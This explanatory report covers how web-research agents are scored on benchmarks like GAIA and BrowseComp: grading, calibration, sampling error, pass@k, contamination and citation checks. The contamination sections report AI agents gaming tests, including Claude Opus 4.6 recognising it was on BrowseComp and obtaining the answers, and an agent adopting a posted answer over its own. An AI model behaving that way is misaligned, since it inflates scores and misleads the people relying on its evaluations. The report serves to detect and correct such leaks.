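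On balance, the reply is convincing for tests of finding facts. The office results strengthen it, because requiring a browser would add work without distinguishing between the best agents if they all meet that requirement almost perfectly. Testers can still allow a browser without requiring one, include some questions whose evidence appears only on screen or after someone sets a filter, and report the score on those questions separately. GAIA already does some of this, with questions that involve images and browsing limited to clicks. Such questions are hard to keep usable, because testers would have to run them on the live web, which changes, or maintain working copies of the websites.

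## Grading the final answer

An agent gives a short answer to each GAIA or BrowseComp question, and a grader compares it with the reference answer. GAIA's grader is a program that matches text, while BrowseComp's is a language model. The two graders make different kinds of mistakes, and an agent's score also depends on luck and on how many attempts the testers allowed.

### Matching the text

GAIA's testers give every agent the same format instructions. The agent has to end with the words "FINAL ANSWER" followed by a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. Unless the question specifies otherwise, numbers must have no commas or units, and text must have no articles or abbreviations.

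A program then applies what Mialon and colleagues call a "quasi exact match". It normalises the answer, removing differences of form that shouldn't count, and checks whether the result is identical to the reference. The rules depend on whether the reference is a number, text or a list. For example, one question comes with a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and asks for the total from food. The reference is 89706.00, and GPT-4's answer of "$89706.00" counted as correct.

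This kind of grader is fast, costs almost nothing and always gives the same answer the same mark. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it can reject a right one. The reference answer to the NASA question is "White; 5876". A program that splits lists at commas and semicolons would find three items in "White; 5,876" and mark it wrong, which is a good reason to forbid commas in numbers. It would also reject "Bombay" if the reference answer were "Mumbai". Mialon and colleagues found that models at GPT-4's level follow the format easily, so such rejections were probably rare.

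Exact matching also gives no credit for a near miss. An agent that finds White's flight rounded to 4 days and 2 hours would answer 5,880 minutes and score zero. Mialon and colleagues wanted grading this strict because a system that makes a mistake 1% of the time still needs a person to check it, unlike one that never makes any. They therefore saw a large practical difference between scores a few points apart.

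### Using a model as the judge

BrowseComp prompts the agent to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A model judge is then given the question, the response and the reference answer, and checks whether the two answers agree without trying to solve the question itself.

A BrowseComp answer that is a year or a count can reasonably be graded without a model judge, but many answers are names and titles that people write in several ways. According to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard that collects published scores, the benchmark's answers are short enough not to need a model judge. Developers do use model judges on the benchmark, including for at least one agent on Steel.dev's list. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes a similar tool, an "equality checker" model, among the firm's grading methods.

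These invented answers show where the two graders are likely to differ:

| Reference | Agent's answer | Text matching | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartsmere | Hartsmere, on the north coast | Wrong | Right |
| Mumbai | Bombay | Wrong | Right |
| White; 5876 | White; 5880 | Wrong | Depends how much error the judge allows |
| Hartsmere | Hartsmere, or possibly Lowick | Wrong | Should be wrong, but a lenient judge may accept it |

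A model judge accepts correct answers that were unfairly rejected, but it also accepts some wrong ones. Mialon and colleagues objected that a judge usually has to be a stronger model than the one it grades, so the strongest model can't be graded this way. They added that judges can have hidden biases, such as preferring whichever option comes first, and that their mistakes aren't always obvious.

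The first objection matters less for BrowseComp, because a model that could never have found Hartsmere can still match two answers that name it. Unnoticed mistakes remain a concern, especially when testers change the judge. For WebArena, the benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes replacing GPT-4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the part of the grader that compares answers loosely, and rewriting the judge's prompt. The new judge may well be better, but a small gap between its scores and older ones could come from the change of judge alone.

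### The case for marking nothing else

Both graders score only the final answer. Mialon and colleagues chose this mainly because most questions can be answered in many valid ways. An agent could learn who was in Pete Conrad's recruitment class from NASA's website or from an encyclopedia, and a grader that required the annotator's steps would penalise a valid alternative. For the same reason, they didn't prescribe tools. They argued that benchmarks that supply their own APIs may end up measuring how well an assistant has learned those APIs.

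Marking only a short answer also keeps writing style out of the score. It takes little work, because nobody has to judge the reasoning when there is a fixed reference answer. Grading by hand gets less practical as tasks get harder. Mialon and colleagues asked how anyone would mark a solution to a maths problem that few people in the world can solve.

They also considered the objection that when an agent fails because its image classifier gave the wrong label, an answer-only score marks the whole system wrong without identifying the faulty part. They replied that the separate parts might not last, because future models could have such abilities built in. That has happened with images, which strong models now read themselves, but agents still depend on an outside search engine, and changing only the retriever can move a score by more than 20 points.

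People can still read an agent's trajectory when only its answer is graded. Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA's simple tasks to make this easy, and counted it as a safeguard against memorised answers. The official GAIA leaderboard accepts a reasoning trace with each answer but doesn't require one, so the safeguard depends on developers choosing to submit traces.

### How sure the agent is

BrowseComp asks agents to report their confidence in each answer, so testers can check whether an agent that reports 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. This helps people using the agent because they have no reference answer to check against.

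Calibration error measures how far an agent falls short of this. Testers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |c_b − a_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, c_b is the group's average confidence and a_b is the share it got right. Suppose an agent answers 20 questions:

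| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 30 points |
| 60% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 10 points |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 5 points |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 19 points. Some testers square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight and produces an error of 22 points here.

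An agent's confidence can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. An agent that gets half its answers right and reports 50% confidence every time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

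### How far luck can move a score

Even with a perfect grader, a benchmark is only a sample of the questions its writers could have asked. With p as the score and n as the number of questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 87% on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions has a 95% margin of error of ±1.9 points. For a score of 75% on the 165 public questions in GAIA's validation set, the margin is ±6.6 points, so two agents that score 72% and 78% there could easily be equally good.

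Scores on smaller question sets are less precise. Steel.dev lists results from Parallel, a company that sells search tools to developers, on a fixed sample of 100 BrowseComp questions. Two of Parallel's configurations scored 58% and 56%, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. On *GAIA Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by researchers at Princeton University, the top two entries scored 64.85% and 64.24%, a difference of one correct answer (107 versus 106).

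Scores for a single difficulty level are even less reliable. The public set has only 26 Level 3 questions, so one question is worth almost four points, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of 19 points.

When two agents answer the same questions, testers can compare them more precisely than this formula allows by looking only at the questions that only one agent solves. Suppose agent A solves 40 BrowseComp questions that B misses, and B solves 20 that A misses. The gap is only 1.6 points, which is within the two-point margin. But if the agents were equally good, the 60 questions would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about once in a hundred times. This check requires both agents' results on each question.

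### Running the same agent again

The formula for sampling error doesn't measure how much the score would change if the same agent tried the same questions again. Mialon and colleagues thought that GAIA was robust to the randomness in how a model generates text, because only the final answer counts. This makes the score robust to differences in phrasing but not in the search, since an agent may open the right Arkle's obituary on one attempt and the cricketer's page on the next. Mialon and colleagues ran each model three times and averaged the scores wherever an API made that possible.

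Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* reports how 15 agents did on repeated runs. It rates how consistent their results were, how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and how well they coped with changes to the task's format. A higher number is better in every column. These are four of the agents:

| Accuracy | Consistency of outcome | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
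| 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to consistency. The least accurate of the 15 agents was as consistent as the most accurate, because it reliably got questions wrong. The agent with 62.8% accuracy was much less predictable, so a developer who ran it once would learn less about which questions it can solve.

The strongest agent also had the least informative confidence. With an AUROC of 0.57, it was hardly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Many users would be better off with the agent that scored 68.5%, whose confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong, unless they planned to check every answer.

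Most published scores still come from one run, including those on Princeton's own leaderboard. The official GAIA leaderboard shows only each system's best run, which raises scores. The best of five runs is on average a little over one standard deviation above the mean, and developers who submit more runs gain more.

### One attempt or several

Some developers report pass@k, the share of questions that an agent answers correctly in at least one of k attempts. If every question has a chance p of success on each try, and the tries are independent,

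pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 30% chance of answering correctly on each try gets a pass@4 of 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The score is higher only because the agent gets four tries at each question and the testers use the reference answer to pick out the successes.

You can't convert a pass@4 back into a single-attempt score either, because real attempts aren't independent. Take two agents that both average 30%. One has a 30% chance on every question and gets a pass@4 of 76%. The other always solves the same 30% of questions and never solves the rest, so its pass@4 is still 30%. Real agents fall somewhere in between:

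| Agent and benchmark | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LThinker++ on BrowseComp | 18.1% | 31.5% (3 attempts) | 45.1% |
| Vanilla-Agent on BrowseComp | 16.0% | 27.3% (3 attempts) | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on WebArena | 68.0% | 74.0% (5 attempts) | 99.7% |

The BrowseComp figures come from Wizwand's *Agentic Web Interaction on BrowseComp-EN (test)*, a page of compiled results, and the WebArena figures come from Anthropic's system card. Opus 4.6 gained only six points from four extra attempts, so it failed about a quarter of the WebArena tasks on every attempt. The BrowseComp agents gained more, as you might expect when success depends on finding the right page by chance.

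Pass@k is useful for showing which questions an agent can answer at least some of the time. It could also measure how often an agent would succeed for a user who can easily check its answers, and BrowseComp's answers are supposed to be easy to check. But the user would have to check them without a reference answer.

Anthropic's 68.0% is the mean of five runs, sometimes written as avg@5, and it estimates what one attempt would score. Some systems have several agents work on a question and return one answer. Their scores are fair as single-answer scores, but these systems usually cost more to run, so readers should compare them with others of similar cost.

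### Scores from 2023 to autumn 2026

GPT-4 with plugins averaged 15% on GAIA in November 2023, while people scored 92%. Mialon and colleagues called the 15% an "oracle" estimate, meaning a generous one, because they had picked the plugins by hand. The result was also hard to reproduce because the plugins changed so often.

By 2025 the best result on Princeton's leaderboard was about 65%, from Claude Opus 4 with a high reasoning budget. Without that setting, the same model scored 57.58% in one harness, at a cost of $1,686, and 30.30% in another, at a cost of $273. More expensive runs didn't always score higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56.36% in a run that cost $131 and 36.97% in one that cost $415.

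The highest score on GAIA's official leaderboard is 93.36%, slightly above the human average. CustomGPT.ai submitted the system, which combines four models, in June 2026. The score is for the questions whose answers are private. The leaderboard no longer accepts results on the public questions, which are described there as "no longer informative".

BrowseComp scores rose even faster:

| Date | System | Score | Setup |
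|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o | 1.9% | With browsing |
| April 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% | Trained for tasks of this kind |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 54.9% | Thinking mode on |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | One agent |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.6% | Several agents |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | One agent |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 93.3% | Several agents |
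| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | Best result at any effort setting |

The scores up to GPT-5 come from Steel.dev, and those for Mythos 5 come from Anthropic's system card, as reported by R&D World (2026). People solved about a quarter of the questions they tried, so Deep Research already outperformed them when OpenAI released the benchmark.

Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 as a single agent with web search, a page fetcher and the ability to call its tools from code. Whenever the agent's history reached 50,000 tokens, it summarized the history and continued from the summary, up to a total of 10 million tokens per question. Most questions needed far fewer, but raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million clearly helped on the hardest ones. Anthropic also turned off extended thinking because the model scored better without it.

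In the multi-agent version, an orchestrator without search tools divided the work among subagents that did the searching. This added 2.8 points, or about 36 questions, which is at the edge of what sampling error could produce. The gain for Mythos 5 was 5.3 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. Anthropic first reported 84.0% and 86.8% for Opus 4.6, then lowered both slightly in March after finding that the model had reached some answers through leaks.

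How a harness manages memory can matter more than using several agents. Steel.dev lists Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, at 69.0% when the harness condenses old history and 78.6% when the harness discards it. GLM-4.7, from Zhipu AI, went from 52.0% to 67.5% with context management.

The newest BrowseComp scores come from OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It lists 91.5% for Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI ran its own models in its research environment or through its API and reported the highest score at any effort setting, but it doesn't give the search tools or token limits used for BrowseComp. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

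The top three scores in that list are too close to rank. Astra leads Opus 5 by about nine questions, each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and picking the best effort setting adds a little more luck.

The grader's mistakes also matter more when scores are this high. Astra scored 91.5%, so about 108 questions were marked wrong. If the judge rejected 1% of right answers, about 12 of those 108 would be right, compared with about 7 of the 614 marked wrong for Deep Research in 2025. Some of the others may have a second valid answer, or evidence that has disappeared from the web, and improving the agent would not gain points on those.

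## Ruling out remembered and leaked answers

A benchmark can overstate an agent's research ability if the model remembers answers from training or finds them posted online with the questions. Both problems tend to grow as a benchmark ages, because newer models train on more recent text and copies of the questions spread to more websites.

### Answering with the tools switched off

The simplest test for remembered answers is to run the benchmark closed-book, with every tool removed. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) did this with six models on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The models' pass@4 scores ranged from 20.4% to 44.5% on BrowseComp and averaged 38.9% across all four benchmarks.

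BrowseComp's question writers checked that OpenAI's models of early 2025 couldn't answer their questions. People solve 30% of the questions with a search engine and at least two hours. About a year after that check, MiniMax M2.5, the model that reached 44.5%, was answering more than 30% correctly with no tools.

That comparison favors the model, because it got four attempts at each question and people got one. If the model got each solved question right in only one of its four attempts, its average for a single attempt would be about 11%. The models were also prompted to make their best educated guess whenever they were uncertain.

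A model can also answer a question closed-book without having memorised it, by reasoning from related facts. Anthropic tried to separate memory from reasoning in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. With no tools and no thinking beforehand, the model scored 24.0% on BrowseComp, but in some responses it worked through the possibilities one by one for more than 5,000 tokens. Among the shorter responses, 15.1% were right, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on how much of the benchmark the model had memorised. Anthropic believes that some answers had leaked online and probably ended up in the training data. With search, the model scored 86.9%, so it needed the web for most of the questions.

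### Searching after the evidence has gone

The *LiveBrowseComp* team then tested what happens when an agent can search but can't find anything that supports the right answer. They took the saved pages of BrowseComp-Plus, deleted every evidence document and gold document from the index, and left the distractors. Every model did worse than it had with no tools at all (both columns show pass@4):

| Model | No tools | Search with the evidence removed |
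|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The team's explanation is that agents guess from memory and then search for confirmation. If they find none, they abandon a guess that was right. The team calls this reliance on memory "intrinsic knowledge dependence". It also explains why so many queries were model-originated, over 60% in the later turns.

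Agents also used little of the evidence available to them. The team counted a supporting page as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three turns. By this measure, four models used between 24.7% and 32.2% of supporting pages. Some unused pages may have supported a clue that the agent had already settled, so these low rates probably overstate the problem. But they fit the earlier finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often retrieved a gold document and still got the question wrong.

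The table is weaker evidence of dependence on memory than it looks, because the two columns differ in more than search. BrowseComp-Plus collected its distractors by searching the web for parts of each question, so they match some of the question's clues. For the Marrow Sisters question, an index without the Skellan Point pages would still contain pages about other lighthouses that storms destroyed, with the names of the engineers who rebuilt them. One of those engineers would then be the best-supported answer in the collection. An agent that changes its answer from Arkle to that engineer is trusting its sources, which is usually what people want.

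The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt asked for a best guess, while the usual search prompt asked for cross-checked sources and no unsupported speculation. A model that half remembers Arkle would name him under the first prompt but might well not under the second. The team thinks a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when a search finds nothing, but someone who has to act on the answer might prefer to be told that the agent found no support for it.

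Testers could measure how much these differences matter by using the same prompt in both conditions and replacing the misleading distractors with pages on unrelated subjects. If the scores then rose most of the way back to 26%, the distractors and the prompt would have caused most of the drop.

### Questions about the last 90 days

To keep agents from answering from memory, the team wrote 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark. They drew on six constantly updated sources: databases of news, films, video games and sports, a list of software vulnerabilities, and the US Geological Survey's earthquake records.

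Recent news can still reach a model quickly through later training, so the team also filtered out anything famous. A film scored well if few people had rated it and it had earned nothing at the box office. For news, a model rated events by audience, fame and impact, and the team kept about 1,000 of 459,000 articles. The team also dropped facts that might change, such as league standings.

One annotator started from *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026, and asked for the title of a film about diaspora and the search for home, made by two production companies and performed by its director. One company is named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. The solver has to recognise this as zero-based budgeting, find the company and look through its films.

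Reviewers tested each question in three ways. They had four models attempt it eight times each with search, then checked each distinct answer against the clues to find any rival answers. Three people tried to solve it, and the team dropped it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes. Reviewers also searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped the question if the older pages were enough to answer it.

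Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored much lower than they had on BrowseComp. These are seven of them, with scores averaged over four attempts:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
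| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The team summarises the fall as 25 to 40 points. Their results show 14 to 36, with nine of the 11 models above 25.

The drop doesn't seem to come from harder questions. Under the same rules, the same people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took about as long on each set.

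The rankings also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth, while GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh. The team concludes that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict how well a model searches for new information. But much of the change comes from DeepSeek v3.2. Without it, the other ten models rank in nearly the same order on both benchmarks, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. The four closed models take the top four places on the new questions, and all four were in the top five on BrowseComp. So a BrowseComp ranking is still quite informative, although it can badly misplace a single model.

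### How much of the fall is memory?

A rough limit comes from combining the closed-book scores with the search scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4% of BrowseComp questions at least once without tools. Suppose that it also got every one of those right whenever it could search. Its 61.4% score would then mean that it solved at least

(61.4 − 20.4) / (100 − 20.4) = 51.5%

of the questions it had never answered from memory. That is still 13 points above its 38.3% on the new questions. Remembered answers can therefore explain at most 10 of the 23 points it lost.

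The same calculation for MiniMax M2.5 gives (60.4 − 44.5) / (100 − 44.5) = 28.6%, nearly the same as its 28.0% on the new questions. Remembered answers could explain its entire drop in score.

A model can also remember part of a chain but not the answer, which this calculation misses. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro knows that a certain publisher brought out many novels about strikes, it has a better place to start looking for *The Winter Timetable*. The number of turns supports this kind of explanation. Agents finished a large cluster of BrowseComp questions within a few turns, as they would if they already suspected the answer, and that cluster mostly disappeared on the new questions.

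Slow indexing could also lower the scores. A search engine may take weeks to pick up an obscure new page, and may then rank it low because few sites link to it. All the agents used a single search service, and the team acknowledges that a model's apparent skill may partly reflect what that service covers. The human results are a good but incomplete answer to this concern. People found the same facts about as often as they found BrowseComp's, but they searched for themselves, while the agents depended on one search service and a page reader that passed on only what seemed relevant to a stated goal. Many of the new questions also came from databases, where agents often make mistakes with filters even on the right site.

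Slow indexing would affect every model, though, so it can't easily explain why GLM 5.1 lost 34 points and DeepSeek v3.2 lost 14.

How the questions were written may matter too. *Test of Time* (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions from dated Wikipedia news items and gave them to three older models without search. All three did worse on events after their training cutoffs, the dates when their training data ends. When another model reworded the questions but not the answer options, the gap shrank for two models and reversed for the third, GPT-4, which went from 1.0 point worse on newer events to 2.8 points better. These effects are much smaller than the drop on the live benchmark, but they show that comparing scores before and after the cutoff measures more than what a model remembers.

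Testers could separate the explanations by running the same models on the same 335 questions a year later. The models' memories wouldn't have changed, so a large rise in scores would mean that the new pages had been hard to find at first. But *LiveBrowseComp* is on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, so some agents might by then find the questions there.

### Answers that turn up during the search

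Search-time contamination happens when an agent finds the test question, its source or its answer on the web during a test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, looked for it in the logs of three research agents from Perplexity, an AI search company. They ran the agents on HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and flagged a question if the agent had retrieved a Hugging Face page with the benchmark's name in its address.

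Each agent had found posted answers to about 3.4% of the questions on HLE, around 1% on SimpleQA, and 2% to 4% on GPQA. In one log, an agent compared its own answer with the posted one and chose the latter.

The agents were more accurate on the flagged HLE questions than on the rest, by over 10 points for one agent and 20 for another. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on the flagged questions fell by about 15 points. Since these were only about 3% of each benchmark, the drop lowers the overall score by roughly half a point.

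Blocking one site doesn't remove every leak. When Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA also fell, most clearly for the agent that searched the most. Pages published after the release must have helped. Some would have been copies or discussions of the questions, and others may have been ordinary useful pages.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, the 2026 study of medical benchmarks, Wang and colleagues distinguish three types of contamination, and detect each in a different way:

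| Type | What the agent retrieves | How they detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | Search results that point to a benchmark, a dataset host or an exam website | Software matches the web addresses against a list of patterns |
| Question-context leakage | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but without the answer | Software finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question, as a share of the question's length |
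| Explicit answer leakage | A page with both the question and its answer | A model judge reads the page |

Checked against people's labels, the model judge found 83% of the answer leaks in one set with no false alarms. In another set, about 95% of the leaks it flagged were real.

The middle type needs care on a web research benchmark, because finding the passage a question came from is a shortcut on an exam but is the task in BrowseComp. An agent that finds the history society's page about Skellan Point has done what the question asked, so a page should count as a leak only if it contains the question's own wording.

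How often agents found answers depended heavily on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues mostly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose full trajectories they could inspect. The agent found the answer to 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) on MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams that many websites have copied. On MedQA, which is drawn from the US licensing exam, it found 34 of 1,273 (3%). When the agent retrieved an answer on MedMCQA, its working prediction was right 19% of the time, rising to 79% one turn later.

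Merely coming across a benchmark's name did not consistently raise or lower scores. On four of the six benchmarks, scores were higher for questions whose search results included a suspicious web address, and on the other two they were lower. This is a reason to doubt any estimate that only counts such addresses.

Wang and colleagues estimate that leaked answers inflated the agent's score by up to 4 points on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. That matches the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on the questions with no suspicious address. But the agent retrieved an actual answer for only three of the 149 questions, and marking those three wrong would lower the score by just 2 points. The rest of the gap may exist because the two groups of questions differ in difficulty.

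An agent can also find many leaked answers without scoring much higher. Gemini Deep Research visited a page with the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without. The leaks hardly mattered because the model could already answer nearly all the questions without search. They would matter a lot on a benchmark where the model did poorly without search.

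Han and colleagues recommended benchmarks designed for searching, such as BrowseComp, over tests of general knowledge. Agents are less likely to answer these benchmarks from memory, at least while a benchmark is new, but people can still post BrowseComp's answers online.

### Correcting a published score

Anthropic published its correction of Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores in March 2026. In the multi-agent test, the model had first scored 86.81%, or 1,099 right answers out of 1,266. An improved detection program then flagged 11 answers that the agents had reached in ways the test didn't intend. Anthropic added the leaked pages to its blocklist and reran those 11 questions. The agents got 8 of them right without the leaks, which lowered the score to 1,096 right answers, or 86.57%.

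For the single-agent score, Anthropic instead counted the three flagged answers as wrong without running the questions again, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The same method would have given the multi-agent system 1,088 right answers, or 85.9%. Running the questions again gives a better estimate of what an agent would score on a web without the leaks. Counting the answers as wrong takes less work and gives a lower limit, which is useful to readers who suspect the tester of being generous.

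When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was rerun on the 11 questions with flagged answers, it got only 5 right, and its multi-agent score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%, according to Anthropic's system card for the model.

These corrections are all smaller than the sampling error of about two points on a BrowseComp score. They cover only the leaks that the program detected, and its earlier version had missed all of them. Answers in a model's training data still look like a bigger problem for BrowseComp than answers found during the test. Anthropic's upper limit for memorised answers in Mythos Preview was about 15%, while the 11 flagged answers from Opus 4.6 were under 1% of the questions.

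Opus 4.6 also recognised during testing that it was taking BrowseComp and obtained the answers, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark* (2026). A tester therefore has to allow for agents that search for a test's answers as well as agents that find them by accident.

### Checks to run before trusting a score

Testers should run a closed-book baseline first because it costs little and needs no search tools. They have to run it for every model, since results vary widely. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports zero correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus for the model it tested without documents, while GPT-5 got 26.2% right with no search. The prompt should ask for a best guess, because a model may otherwise not give an answer it has memorized. The baseline should allow the same number of attempts as the run with search.

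*REDSearcher* (2026) recommends looking at the gain from tools, meaning the score with search minus the score without. This can be unfair to a model that knows a lot. Suppose one agent scores 80% with search and 40% without, and another scores 70% and 10%. The second gains more, 60 points against 40. But if both keep the answers they already knew, each solves two thirds of the questions it couldn't answer from memory (40 of 60, and 60 of 90). Reporting that share alongside the total shows more clearly how well each one searches.

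Blocklists stop an agent from reaching known copies of a benchmark. For HLE, Anthropic blocks sites that discuss the test in both the search tool and the page fetcher. *MCP-Flow* (2025) used a simpler filter for GAIA that deleted terms such as "GAIA" and "HuggingFace" from the agent's search queries. This prevents the agent from searching for the benchmark by name, but an ordinary query can still return a copy. The filter would also interfere with searches about the Gaia space telescope. A blocklist can only contain pages that somebody has found, and Anthropic had to extend its blocklist after the scores were published.

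Benchmark makers sometimes add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the questions in their training data and remove them. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA with the string removed. Requiring registration to access a dataset has the same weakness, because anyone who registers can post an open copy.

Testers should therefore also audit the logs after a run. Software can search the retrieved pages for the exact wording of each question, and a model judge can check the flagged pages for answers. For HLE, Anthropic has a model review every transcript and counts confirmed leaks as wrong answers. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From* (2026) similarly checked a company's training data for runs of eight words shared with benchmark questions. It found four messages, all from internal testing sessions in which somebody had typed benchmark questions into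 the product. The company had already excluded those accounts from its training data, but another developer might not have.

An audit can show that an agent saw a leaked answer without showing that the leak caused the agent to answer correctly. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) proposes giving agents either the correct value or a matched incorrect one and checking whether scores rise or fall. If an agent reports the wrong birthplace because a planted page names it, the agent would presumably have copied the right one too.

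Auditors need access to an agent's trajectories, but commercial research agents usually return only a summary and a list of sources. Publishing the logs lets outsiders check them, but it can also put the questions and answers on the web, where later agents can find them. Giving auditors private access would avoid that, though readers would have to trust the auditors.

The strongest protection is to use questions that appear on no website and in no model's training data. GAIA keeps the answers to its test questions private and asks people not to repost the 165 public questions or train on them. Its leaderboard no longer ranks results on the public questions, but outside testers still use them because they can grade the answers without submitting anything. The Princeton team did this for its *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). Scores on the public questions are fine for comparing two versions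 of the same agent, but they are weak evidence of how an agent would do on new questions.

Fresh questions must come from sources published after the models' training cutoffs. *BioStudyBench* (2026) uses only biomedical papers that first appeared after June 2026, the latest cutoff of any model it tests. It dates each paper by its earliest version anywhere, which ruled out 95 candidates that had already appeared as preprints. Asking a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is not a substitute, because models still use the later knowledge.

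Fresh questions also go out of date quickly. The film *Where do I go from Here?* came out in March 2026, and according to the cutoffs in *BioStudyBench*, both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 trained on data from after its release. The film is obscure enough that their training data may not mention it. Anyone testing either model on the 335 questions should rerun the closed-book test instead of relying on the result from May.

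## Checking the evidence behind an answer

An agent that remembers an answer, or copies it from a leaked page, may have little evidence for it. Testers can catch some of these cases by checking which supporting pages the agent found and which it cited. This is the lightest form of process-based evaluation, since nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning or the order of its searches. Benchmarks such as TRACE also score the agent's steps.

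### Four measures on a small trajectory

Suppose people have labelled five evidence documents for the Marrow Sisters question: the record dealer's listing, the history society's page, a coastal authority report on the rebuilding, Tobias Arkle's obituary and a newspaper article about his career. The obituary and the article both give his birthplace, so they are also gold documents.

The agent's searches return the listing, the history society's page and the obituary, along with a dozen irrelevant pages. It answers "Hartsmere" and explains itself in four claims:

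| Claim | Page cited |
|---|---|
| The album cover shows Skellan Point | None |
| A storm destroyed the lighthouse and the authority rebuilt it | A tourist office's page, which is not on the list |
| Arkle designed the new tower | The history society's page |
| Arkle was born in Hartsmere | The obituary |

Testers can then calculate four measures:

- Evidence recall is the share of the labelled documents that the agent retrieved: 3 of 5, or 60%.
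- Citation coverage is the share of its claims that carry a citation: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- Citation precision is the share of its cited pages that are on the list: 2 of 3, or 67%.
- Citation recall is the share of the labelled documents that it cited: 2 of 5, or 40%.

The agent that guessed Arkle's name retrieves only the obituary and cites it. Its citation precision is 100%, better than the careful agent's, but its evidence recall and citation recall are both 20%. Grading on citation precision alone would therefore score the guessing agent above the careful one.

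### Citations on BrowseComp-Plus

*BrowseComp-Plus* told its agents to cite documents in the explanation of each answer, then compared the citations with the labelled evidence. These are the results with the stronger retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B:

| Model | Correct answers | Evidence recall | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 79.0% | 83.4% | 62.3% |
| o3 | 63.5% | 73.2% | 91.8% | 56.2% |
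| Claude Opus 4 | 36.1% | 50.8% | 58.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4% | 36.9% | 58.5% | 28.2% |

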